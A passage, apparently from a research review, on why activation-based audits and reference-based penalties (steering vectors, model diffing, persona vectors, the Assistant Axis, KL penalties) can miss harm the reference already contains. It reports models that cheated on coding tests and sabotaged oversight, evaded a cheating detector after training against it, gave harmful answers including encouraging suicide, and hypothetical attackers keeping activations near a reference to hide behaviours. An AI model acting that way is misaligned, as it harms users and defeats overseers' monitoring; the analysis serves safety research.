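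The subtracted examples are the reference, and they help define the trait. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes a vector that contrasts positive with negative sentiment from one that contrasts positive sentiment with its absence. The two can point in different directions because the average for neutral text does not have to lie on the line between the positive and negative averages.

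### Mean-centring

Many behaviours have no obvious opposite to subtract. A developer who wants fantasy stories, for example, can't easily collect examples of the opposite of fantasy. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed subtracting the average over general training text instead. They treat each activation x from the target dataset as a sum of three parts:

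x = a·f + b + noise

Here f is the direction of the target feature, a is its strength in that example, and b is an offset common to all the model's activations. The noise is everything else specific to the example.

1. Averaged over many examples, the noise tends to zero, which leaves ā·f + b, where ā is the average strength.
2. The average over general training text is assumed to be roughly b.
3. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves ā·f, the feature alone.

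Jorgensen and colleagues found this offset in practice. Activations leaned in a common direction at every layer of the GPT-2 models, and also in GPT-J and, to a much lesser extent, Llama 2.

The researchers compared vectors for three story genres by listing the tokens that best matched each one at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the top five tokens were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", the science fiction list included "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious". When they steered GPT-2 Small with centred vectors, its stories used more words from the target genre and fewer from the original one.

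In another test, GPT-2 Small completed toxic comments. A centred vector based on affectionate passages reduced toxicity more than the same vector without centring, and more than a vector computed from "Love" minus "Hate". The third test used function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not seem to predict where it would help.

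Postmus and Abreu (2024) later confirmed the benefit on GPT-J in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*. They also tested conceptors, which are matrices that describe both where a set of activations lies and how it spreads in different directions. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer and settings.

| Task | Vector | Centred vector | Conceptor | Centred conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
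| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalise a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Centring nearly doubled the steering vector's accuracy on two of the five tasks. But an uncentred conceptor was more accurate than a centred vector on all five, so the examples contained useful information that averaging removed.

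### What the subtraction hides

The average activation over general text is the offset plus the average level of every feature in that text, including harmful ones. The second step of the derivation assumes that this average is just the offset.

Suppose activations have only three coordinates, which measure the common offset, prejudice and fantasy.

| | Offset | Prejudice | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
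| Average over fantasy stories | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Average over general text | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Steering vector | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The stories are as prejudiced as the general text, so the vector's prejudice component is zero. Because the general text is a contaminated reference, the vector is the same as it would be if neither dataset contained any prejudice. If the stories had a prejudice level of 3 instead of 4, the vector would be (0, −1, 3). A reader might conclude that fantasy opposes prejudice, even though the stories still contain three-quarters as much of it as the general text.

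A trait can also disappear because the reference includes the target examples. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut of subtracting the average over the full dataset when there are no matched opposites. If a share p of the dataset shows the behaviour, the vector is (1 − p) times the difference between the examples that show it and the rest. The vector has the right direction, but it shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common and is zero if every example shows it.

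Averages also lose traits that vary in both directions. Suppose prejudice is 4 in every general text, but 54 in half the stories and −46 in the other half. Both averages are 4, so the difference is again zero. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* also notes that large responses from single examples can cancel in a difference in means. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, propose passing activations through random nonlinear functions before averaging, which can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means. In the example, the average absolute value of the prejudice coordinate is 50 in the stories and 4 in the general text. Pham and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of activations, that their method recovers a signal the ordinary vector lacks if the difference in variance is large enough compared with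 the difference in means.

The prejudice examples are derived mathematically rather than observed, but they also hold for real models because subtraction removes a shared component whatever its direction. Jorgensen's experiments measured how well the vectors steered and did not include a harmful trait known to be present in both datasets, so they can't be used to estimate how often a vector hides something dangerous.

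### Rare features and small samples

Averaging also dilutes rare features. Suppose a dangerous feature has a size of 50 in one fantasy story in a thousand and is absent from all other text. It shifts the average over the stories by only 0.05, so the fantasy vector turns by less than one degree. Yet in the stories that contain it, the feature is almost 17 times as large as the fantasy component. If the feature is equally common in general text, subtracting the general average removes even the 0.05 shift.

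The dilution is worse for features that appear only briefly, because Jorgensen and colleagues average over all the tokens in a text. If every story is 250 tokens long and the feature is active on one token of one story, the shift is 0.0002.

All this assumes that the dataset contains the rare case. Jorgensen and colleagues built their sample of general text from 200 web pages. A sample of that size would miss a one-in-a-thousand text about 82% of the time (0.999^200). If the sample does include one such text, that text moves the average by 0.25, five times the true amount. A developer would need about 3,000 texts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Jorgensen and colleagues also left out texts of 500 tokens or more, so a feature found only in documents that long could not have entered their average.

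A steering vector can stay nearly the same as more data is added and still miss a rare feature. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how stable these vectors are on 36 datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs of examples had a similarity above 0.95 to one computed from 500 pairs. This is good evidence that 150 pairs are enough to find the main direction. But in the fantasy example, the vectors with and without the rare feature have a similarity of 0.9999, so this test could not distinguish them. A sample of 500 would also miss a one-in-a-thousand case 61% of the time.

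### Centring on the mean of class means

A newer method replaces general text with a reference built from several named classes, such as different emotions or personality traits. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, average the activations within each class, then average those class means, so every class counts equally however many examples it has. Each class's vector starts as its own mean minus this common centre.

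Subtracting the average activation still removes whatever all the classes share, and a trait's apparent size depends on which other classes the developer included.

- If all four have a prejudice level of 4, the centre is 4 and prejudice is 0 in every vector.
- If three have a level of 4 and one has 0, the centre is 3. Prejudice is 1 in three of the vectors and −3 in the other.
- If only one has a level of 4, the centre is 1. Prejudice is 3 in that class's vector and −1 in the others.

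A class with a prejudice level of 4 can therefore have a prejudice component of 0, 1 or 3.

Xenos and colleagues then filter each vector, keeping only its components along directions in which the target's activations lie far from the centre and those of the other classes stay close to it. This is meant to remove incidental differences in topic or style, which centring leaves in place unless the classes share them equally. Such differences easily get into the data. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering and concept detection, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained a concept, while the model to be steered wrote the ones that didn't. A vector computed from these examples can include the difference between the two models' styles along with the concept.

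To test the filter, Xenos and colleagues built training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. With centring alone, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic's direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. With the filter, the similarity was 0.071 and the score was 0.543. This is clear evidence that the filter removes an unwanted topic without anyone having to specify it. The same mathematics implies that the filter could remove a harmful trait that the target really has, if the trait is just as strong or variable in the other classes, but Xenos and colleagues did not test that case.

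### Where zero lies when a feature is removed

Developers also use these vectors to remove a feature, which requires deciding what level counts as absent. One method, directional ablation, sets the activation's component along the feature's direction to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zero has no special meaning here, because typical activations often lie far from it and most behaviours have a typical level other than "none".

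Suppose the component along the refusal direction averages 10 when a model complies with a request and 13 when it refuses. Setting it to 0 moves it 10 below the complying average, more than three times the gap between complying and refusing. Marshall and colleagues instead treat refusal as an affine function of the activation, meaning a direction plus an offset. Their edit replaces the component with the complying average plus α times the gap. In the example, α = 0 gives 10 and α = 1 gives 13.

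The affine edit was tested on ten models. In one with a recurrent architecture, directional ablation produced nonsense, while the affine edit left the text coherent. In Llama 3 8B, α controlled refusal more consistently than adding a vector did, though not perfectly. These results support the argument that the zero point matters, at least for refusal.

However, the corrected zero point is also an average over a reference group. In the fantasy example, if a developer used general text as the reference for removing prejudice, the edit would set prejudice to 4, its usual level. Setting it to 0 might not remove it either, because 0 may not correspond to text without prejudice. To find the right value, the developer needs examples known to be free of prejudice.

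### How reliable the vectors are

A vector can also fail to control the trait it was built for. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested difference-in-means vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. On several sets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. The researchers had balanced the data so that the desired answer was "A" as often as "B", which should cancel any preference for a letter when the activations are averaged. The vector's effect still depended strongly on which letter marked the desired answer.

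Later work helps explain such failures. Braun found that steering works better when the differences within individual pairs point in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlap little along the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covered 50 behaviours, found that the size of the average difference explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering quality. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the most common kind of failure occurred on prompts whose activations pointed away from the steering direction. This kind made up 30% to 90% of failed prompts, depending on the test.

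Steering usually changes other behaviours too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected each of 66 others in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. Similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that steering with it would leave refusals unchanged.

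Successful steering does not show what a vector represents either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, many different vectors have the same effect on a model's output, because later layers ignore some directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, two sentiment vectors from different methods had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their measured effects hardly differed. The proof is more convincing than this experiment, because the effects could also be similar if neither vector does much.

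Steering still controls models less well than a good prompt. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that prompting beat every steering method they tested, although differences in means were among the best ways to detect a concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and measured their side effects. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than the main prompting method without also doing more damage elsewhere. Xenos and colleagues report better results for their filtered vectors, which beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion but not on the AxBench concepts.

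### When a shared component should go

A defender of mean-centring can reply that the purpose of the method is to remove shared components. In the fantasy example, adding the uncentred average (10, 4, 3) to an ordinary activation of (10, 4, 0) gives (20, 8, 3), which doubles the prejudice. Adding the centred vector gives (10, 4, 3), which leaves the prejudice unchanged. Leaving the shared trait out of the vector is therefore both safer and more effective for steering.

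Centring also helps researchers find features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to split activations into many separate features. In a protein model, researchers found 100 known biological concepts using an autoencoder with 2,048 features when they centred the activations first, but 73 using one with 8,192 features and no centring. Because each activation stays separate, subtracting the mean only reduces a rare feature of size 50 to 49.95 in the text where it occurs. The subtraction does hide constant features, but rare ones get lost only when researchers average the activations.

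The reply is right about steering, but it is a mistake to read the vector as a full account of the behaviour. An auditor might see "enchanted" and "magical" among the top tokens for fantasy and conclude that the stories contain nothing harmful. A developer might subtract a vector for a harmful trait and assume that the trait is gone, when the vector covered only the part that the reference lacked. The same applies to persona vectors, which are differences in mean activation for character traits. Keeping both averages and their difference would preserve the shared prejudice level of 4, but the auditor could recognise it only if they already knew which direction represents prejudice and what level an unprejudiced text has.

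## Comparing a model's activations with its original or usual state

Researchers can also compare a model's activations with its own, instead of with an average over other text. The reference is then the same model before some training, or the same model when it behaves as usual. The before-and-after version, which researchers call model diffing, is a subtraction on the same text:

change = activation after training − activation before training

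Anything the two sets of activations share cancels out, as with steering vectors. This helps an auditor see what fine-tuning changed, because fine-tuning leaves most of a model as it was, but the comparison also leaves out any fault the model had before fine-tuning.

### Features that grow after harmful fine-tuning

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used model diffing to study the causes of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour described earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each dataset. The reference was GPT-4o before this training. A sparse autoencoder split both models' activations into 2.1 million features, and for each feature the researchers computed

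change = average activation in the fine-tuned model − average activation in the original

over the same 44 test prompts. They then looked for features that caused the misbehaviour.

1. They ranked the features by how much they had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned.
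3. They subtracted the directions with the strongest effects from the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour decreased.

Of the ten features they chose, the one with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking. They called it the "toxic persona" feature because the documents that activated it most were mainly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across these datasets.

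The feature also became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but the feature was more active than in a version that didn't cheat. In further tests, the cheating model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This is good evidence that comparing activations can reveal a harmful change that a behavioural test misses.

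The researchers knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, which made the search easier. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona feature came 58th and three sarcasm-related features came between 45th and 73rd. An auditor who read the top hundred would have found all four. Two of the ten features were not in the top thousand.

If fine-tuning left a fault in the original model and its activations on the relevant prompts unchanged, every feature behind the fault would have a change of zero. Wang and colleagues describe a possible reference model with such a fault, a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained without refusals. Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to the test prompts were misaligned. In about half of these, it recommended suicide to users who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their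 lives. The researchers found this by reading and grading the answers.

The zero difference follows from the formula. Wang and colleagues did not check it by planting a fault in both models, but the subtraction hardly needs testing. It is still unknown how often the models that auditors use as references contain serious faults.

The ranking also puts the largest increases first, so a feature that helps the model refuse dangerous requests would end up at the bottom of the list if fine-tuning weakened it.

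### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Model diffing can work even when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested it on 33 models with known training aims. Some had learned false facts, some had been trained on harmful advice, and one had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and also used them to steer the fine-tuned model.

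The activation differences pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "Culinary", and steering made the model write about cakes. GPT-5 was then asked to work out each model's training aim, with or without this information. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject.

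| What GPT-5 had | Extra prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results from activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The result is impressive, but narrow training makes the task unusually easy. When every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme even on unrelated text. Mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of themed and unrelated data, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A faint trace therefore doesn't show that training was harmless.

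Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, made the comparison more sensitive by using the models' outputs. At each position in ordinary text, they found the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most, then counted how often each token appeared in these lists. This worked better than activation differences at every mixture of fine-tuning and unrelated data they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated data. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The choice of text still mattered, since a multilingual collection revealed behaviours that depended on the prompt's language.

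*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a general form for methods that compare weights or activations. They subtract a reference from the suspect model, extract a few directions from the difference and translate those directions into words. Better translation can make a faint difference readable, but it can't recover what the subtraction removed.

### Screening data against the model's own answers

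A developer would prefer to find harmful data before training on it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, proposed doing this with vectors for traits such as evil or sycophancy. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for the score of a training example:

score = v · [ a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's own answer) ]

Here v is the trait's vector and a is the activation for a prompt and an answer. The reference is the answer the model would naturally give to the same prompt. A high score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait.

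If a training answer has a level of 5 along the evil vector and the model's own answer has a level of 1, the score is the difference, 4. If the model's own answer also has a level of 5, the score is 0, although the training answer is as evil as before. Zero may be a good forecast of how much training will change the model, since training it to do what it already does should change little. But a check for harmful data that relied on this score would miss the evil answer.

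*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's team found a strong correlation between a model's shift along a persona vector during fine-tuning and how much of the trait it later showed. Kowal and colleagues independently tested the method for screening training data on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the models. The method did well on medical advice and opinions, where the harmful data resembled the behaviour they were testing for. It was less reliable on mathematics problems with wrong solutions, even though training on these also made the models more evil.

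Comparing the training answers with the model's own answers sometimes helped. On the mathematics data, a simpler score that used only the training answers failed completely in some tests where the comparison still worked. On a real collection of assistant conversations, though, the simpler score gave the best result. Training on the 5% of examples with the safest scores produced an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset, and the model followed instructions equally well. Computing the simpler score also took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 142, because the model didn't have to write its own answers.

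None of these experiments used a model whose natural answers already showed the trait as strongly as the training data, so they did not test that failure, which also follows only from the formula. A related result from Wang and colleagues suggests that screening should consider a model's existing faults. When they fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless human-written data, its misalignment rose to as much as three times the original level. A screen for harmful training answers would probably pass such data.

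Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether persona vectors can predict how much damage a dataset will do. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts, using two datasets for each. One came from a model instructed to assert the false version, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the dataset from the instructed model caused more misalignment.

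The researchers used matching datasets with the true fact as their reference, not the model's natural answers. Both false datasets scored higher than their references on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the comparison detected a problem. Llama Guard, a safety filter, did worse, flagging at most 2.2% of any false dataset. But the two false datasets had similar scores on all eight traits, so the scores did not show which was more dangerous. The resulting models differed in how strongly they still believed the true fact while asserting the false one, which none of the eight vectors measured.

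### Distance from the usual Assistant

A comparison with the model's usual state can run while the model is in use. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a chat model had moved from its normal character, the helpful Assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions, both as themselves and in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is

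axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation over fully played roles

An activation's component along this axis shows how Assistant-like the model currently is. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to their usual level. They drifted from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

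To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues cap the activation from below. If h is the activation, v the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the threshold, the rule is

new h = h − v · min( h·v − τ, 0 )

With a threshold of 5, a component of 3 rises to 5, while a component of 7 stays the same. The researchers set the threshold, τ, at the 25th percentile of the component's values across 912,000 responses, which included both role-play and ordinary answers. They report that this was also close to the average for the Assistant.

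Capping activations in several layers at once, which needs no retraining, cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. The researchers chose the threshold and layers using the same kinds of test, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%.

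The cap leaves an activation unchanged if its component is already above the threshold, so any fault in the Assistant's usual behaviour is part of the reference. If the Assistant usually flatters users, for example, the activations behind a flattering answer can already be above the threshold. This example is inferred from the cap's formula. Lu and colleagues found that models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but their tests used openly harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack.

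In tests, distance from the Assistant was only a rough measure of danger. The correlation between a model's position on the axis and its later rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The normal range also depends on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the axis in Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.969. The model's average default state was above the English-calibrated threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages, the cap would change ordinary activations,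 which is a false alarm.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that developers may need a separate threshold for each language. That would prevent these false alarms, but it could also lower the safety standard for some languages. The default state is further from the English Assistant in languages with less training data, and earlier research found models less safe in such languages. If the two are connected, developers who based a threshold on a language's own default would be using a less safe state as the reference.

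### Directions outside the measurement

Even with a sound reference, a fault can score zero because nobody measured the relevant direction. For example, if a trait's vector is (1, 0) and training changes the activation by (0, 50), the change is large but its component along the vector is zero. The same problem can affect measurements that use persona vectors or the Assistant Axis, and audits that monitor only the toxic persona feature.

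Wang and colleagues found a partial example. Some versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written answers gave misaligned answers even though the toxic persona feature was not very active. These models were also rather incoherent, and when the researchers excluded the incoherent ones, misalignment fell below 1%. One feature therefore doesn't cover every kind of misaligned answer, but this is weak evidence that a coherent, dangerous model could go undetected in this way.

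*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method could not extract a vector for certain traits, although the researchers could transfer one from a related fine-tuned model. A developer who tried only the standard method might wrongly conclude that the model lacked those traits.

An attacker could train a model to keep its activations near the reference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) considers an attacker who does this by adding a training penalty, but tests the idea on only one hidden behaviour.

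### What training changed and what was there before

A difference contains no information about the starting level. If a harmful feature rises from 0 to 3 in one model and from 4 to 7 in another, the change is 3 in both. If it stays at 0 in one and at 4 in another, the change is 0 in both. Neither more data nor a better way of reading the difference can separate these cases.

Models can contain representations of harmful personas before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations from before chat training, and the autoencoder already contained the toxic persona feature. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested persona vectors at five checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model. The persona vectors changed the model's behaviour 3 to 10 times as much as random vectors or vectors computed from shuffled labels. These results show that fine-tuning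 can strengthen something already in the model. They don't show that the original models were dangerous, because a model can represent an evil character without behaving like one.

One response is to use an older reference. Minder and colleagues compared ten of their fine-tuned models with the pretrained model instead of the chat model. The difference then also included the changes from chat training, but GPT-5 identified the narrow training aim about as well as it had when the chat model was the reference. An older reference can therefore reveal earlier changes without necessarily hiding recent ones. Comparison with the pretrained model still can't reveal a fault from pretraining. The only older reference is the untrained network, and the difference from that includes everything the model has learned.

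An older reference also makes the difference harder to interpret. *Activation-matched Finetuning* compared pretrained and chat models to study censorship of topics that are sensitive in China. The comparison could link the difference to training after pretraining, but it could not show that anyone had added the censorship deliberately.

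## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

A method of explaining networks called integrated gradients has the same weakness in its simplest form. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to divide the credit for a prediction among the network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The user first picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For an input x and a baseline b,

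credit for input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope

where the slope is how fast the output changes with input i, averaged along the straight line from b to x. If xᵢ equals bᵢ, the credit is zero, however much the output depends on that input.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk, with a baseline that sets every input to zero. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but it gets no credit for the prediction because it matches the baseline. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.1 for each degree of fever plus 0.15 for each unit of blood sugar below 5. A patient with two degrees of fever and a blood sugar of zero then has a predicted risk of 0.95.

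- If the baseline is no fever and a blood sugar of 0, fever gets 0.2 and blood sugar gets 0.
- If the baseline is no fever and a blood sugar of 5, fever gets 0.2 and blood sugar gets 0.75.

The credits always add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. This holds for both baselines here, so checking the sum would not reveal the omission. Sundararajan's team also advises choosing a baseline with an output near zero. Following that advice would rule out the all-zero patient, whose predicted risk is 0.75, but not a black image, whose output is near zero. If a user explains a picture of a killer whale with a black baseline, the whale's black skin gets no credit. The method is meant to ignore missing pixels, but with this baseline the formula treats every black pixel as missing.

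*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes the score as "blind to the common information between the baseline and the input". Similarly, a KL penalty does not detect test deletion that the trained policy shares with the base policy. But in some of the eight cases, the method fails even though the difference from the reference is not zero.

### The cases side by side

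In the last column of the table, "proved" refers to a theorem and "observed" to an experiment. "Derived" means the failure follows from the formula or a worked example, but no experiment described here tested it.

| Case | Reference | Deviation measure | What the score can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare action with extreme reward | Base policy | KL divergence | A disaster that happens very rarely | Proved possible for heavy-tailed rewards or losses |
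| Unfamiliar situation | Model that imitates people | KL divergence | Reward-seeking that no person would do | Proved for an idealised imitator; mild form observed |
| Faulty or moving base policy | Base policy or a recent copy | KL divergence | Faults already in the reference | Proved and observed for a fixed reference; derived for a moving one |
| Preference training | Reference model's probabilities for two answers | Gap between log-ratios | Probability that moves to other answers | Proved in simplified settings; observed |
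| World compared with its start or an inactive agent | Starting state or inaction baseline | Reachability or attainable utility | Disabling an off switch; further damage after the penalty reaches its maximum | Observed in gridworlds |
| Action compared with doing nothing | Stepwise inaction baseline | Reachability or attainable utility | Harm that inaction would also cause | Derived; failure to rescue observed in a gridworld |
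| Steering vector | Average activation over other text | Difference in means | Shared traits and rare features | Derived |
| Model compared with its original or usual state | Earlier or usual activations | Difference, or position along one direction | Existing faults and unmeasured directions | Derived |

The evidence is strongest for preference training, where theory and experiments on real language models agree. For activations, the failures follow from simple arithmetic, so they almost certainly can occur. We don't know how often any of the eight occurs in deployed systems.

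### What causes each failure

A reference most often hides harm because it already contains that harm. This is true of the base policy that hacks, the general text that is as prejudiced as the stories, and the original model that had the fault before fine-tuning. It is also true of both inaction baselines when doing nothing crashes a car. A cleaner reference would reveal the harm in all these cases, but a heavier penalty would not.

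An imitator in an unfamiliar situation has a milder fault, because it is too uncertain to rule out the harm. This failure doesn't depend on averaging over situations, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds even though they calculate the divergence for the sequence of observations that makes it largest.

In the case where a disaster happens once in a thousand episodes, the base policy is a sound reference, but averaging hides the disaster. Averaging activations dilutes a rare feature in the same way.

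Errors in the reward can also contribute to the failure. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who uses no KL penalty and keeps only the answers whose proxy reward is above a threshold. They assume that the error in the reward is independent of true utility. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the tail of true utility, raising the threshold eventually brings the average utility of the kept answers back to the average for all answers. If the error's tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the kept answers grows without limit. Replacing KL with another measure therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

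In preference training, both answers are correctly measured as less likely than under the reference, but their shared fall cancels out in the loss. An impact penalty could fail in a similar way even with a sound baseline. Krakovna and colleagues discuss penalising a loss of empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future state. Suppose the agent could reach states A and B in the baseline, but its action makes B unreachable and C reachable. It can still reach two states, so its empowerment may be unchanged and the penalty zero. Relative reachability compares the states one at a time before averaging, so losing B gives a penalty of 1/3.

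With steering vectors and before-and-after comparisons, cancellation is just another way to describe a contaminated reference.

A measure can also ignore one direction of change, as loss-only impact penalties and the cap on the Assistant Axis do. The off-switch failure required both a loss-only measure and a baseline in which the agent had shut down.

Finally, a moving reference can catch up with the agent, as happens with reference resets and the stepwise baseline. Freezing the reference would prevent this but bring back problems that the moving reference solved, such as the incentive to return a rescued vase to the belt.

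### When training searches for what the score misses

A gap in a score is more dangerous if training optimises against the score. Suppose an agent can choose between one safe plan with a reward of 9 and a thousand harmful plans with a reward of 10 each. A penalty subtracts 5 from 999 of the harmful plans but misses one. The penalty would be an excellent detector, since it catches 99.9% of the harmful plans. But an agent that maximises reward minus penalty will choose the one it misses, because that plan's total is 10, compared with 9 for the safe plan and 5 for the other harmful plans.

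Training with a KL or impact penalty does this kind of maximising, and it can favour the policies that the penalty misses. In an example from Kwa's team, training passes the mean reward through a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid, and then subtracts the KL divergence. Once the mean reward is large, raising it further adds almost nothing, so the main way to improve the total is to reduce the divergence. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can have a very large mean reward and almost no divergence. All near-optimal policies then have a divergence close to zero, and if true utility has light tails, they are hardly better than the base policy.

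In real training, models don't find every gap, and they find some more easily than others. Li and colleagues gave a base model two kinds of wrong answer that the verifier accepted, one that was the same string on every prompt and one that was different for each prompt. They then compared two repairs to the verifier, which removed the same number of errors but each removed a different kind. After training, the model's accuracy was 98.7% with the shared answer removed and 90.9% with the prompt-specific answers removed. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 percentage points. The number of errors left in a score is therefore a poor guide to how much damage they will do in training.

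A steering vector or an audit of activations involves no such search. If the developer computes the score only after training, nothing pushed the model towards a low score during training, and any fault the score misses is hidden by accident. Preference training is an intermediate case. It minimises a loss that does not reward moving probability to harmful answers but does not prevent it either.

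An audit loses this advantage if developers later train on its score. In *hacktrace* (2026), a coding model trained with a penalty from a text-based cheating detector learned to cheat without triggering it, while a detector left out of that training still flagged 96% of the cases. Training against a detector doesn't always defeat it, since the paper's own detector held up as a penalty over 120 steps of training with a larger model. Choosing the training run with the best audit score out of many also optimizes for that score, but more weakly than training on it.

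### Whether one right reference exists

Designers might hope that each method has one correct reference and that they only need to find it. Research on integrated gradients gives little support for this. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* goes through the obvious alternatives to a black image:

- The valid image furthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, but it contains a lot of information about the input and so doesn't represent missing information.
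- A blurred copy of the input favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change.
- An image of random noise will match some of the input's pixels by chance.
- Averaging over many random baselines reduces this last problem, but the user then has to choose a distribution of baselines.

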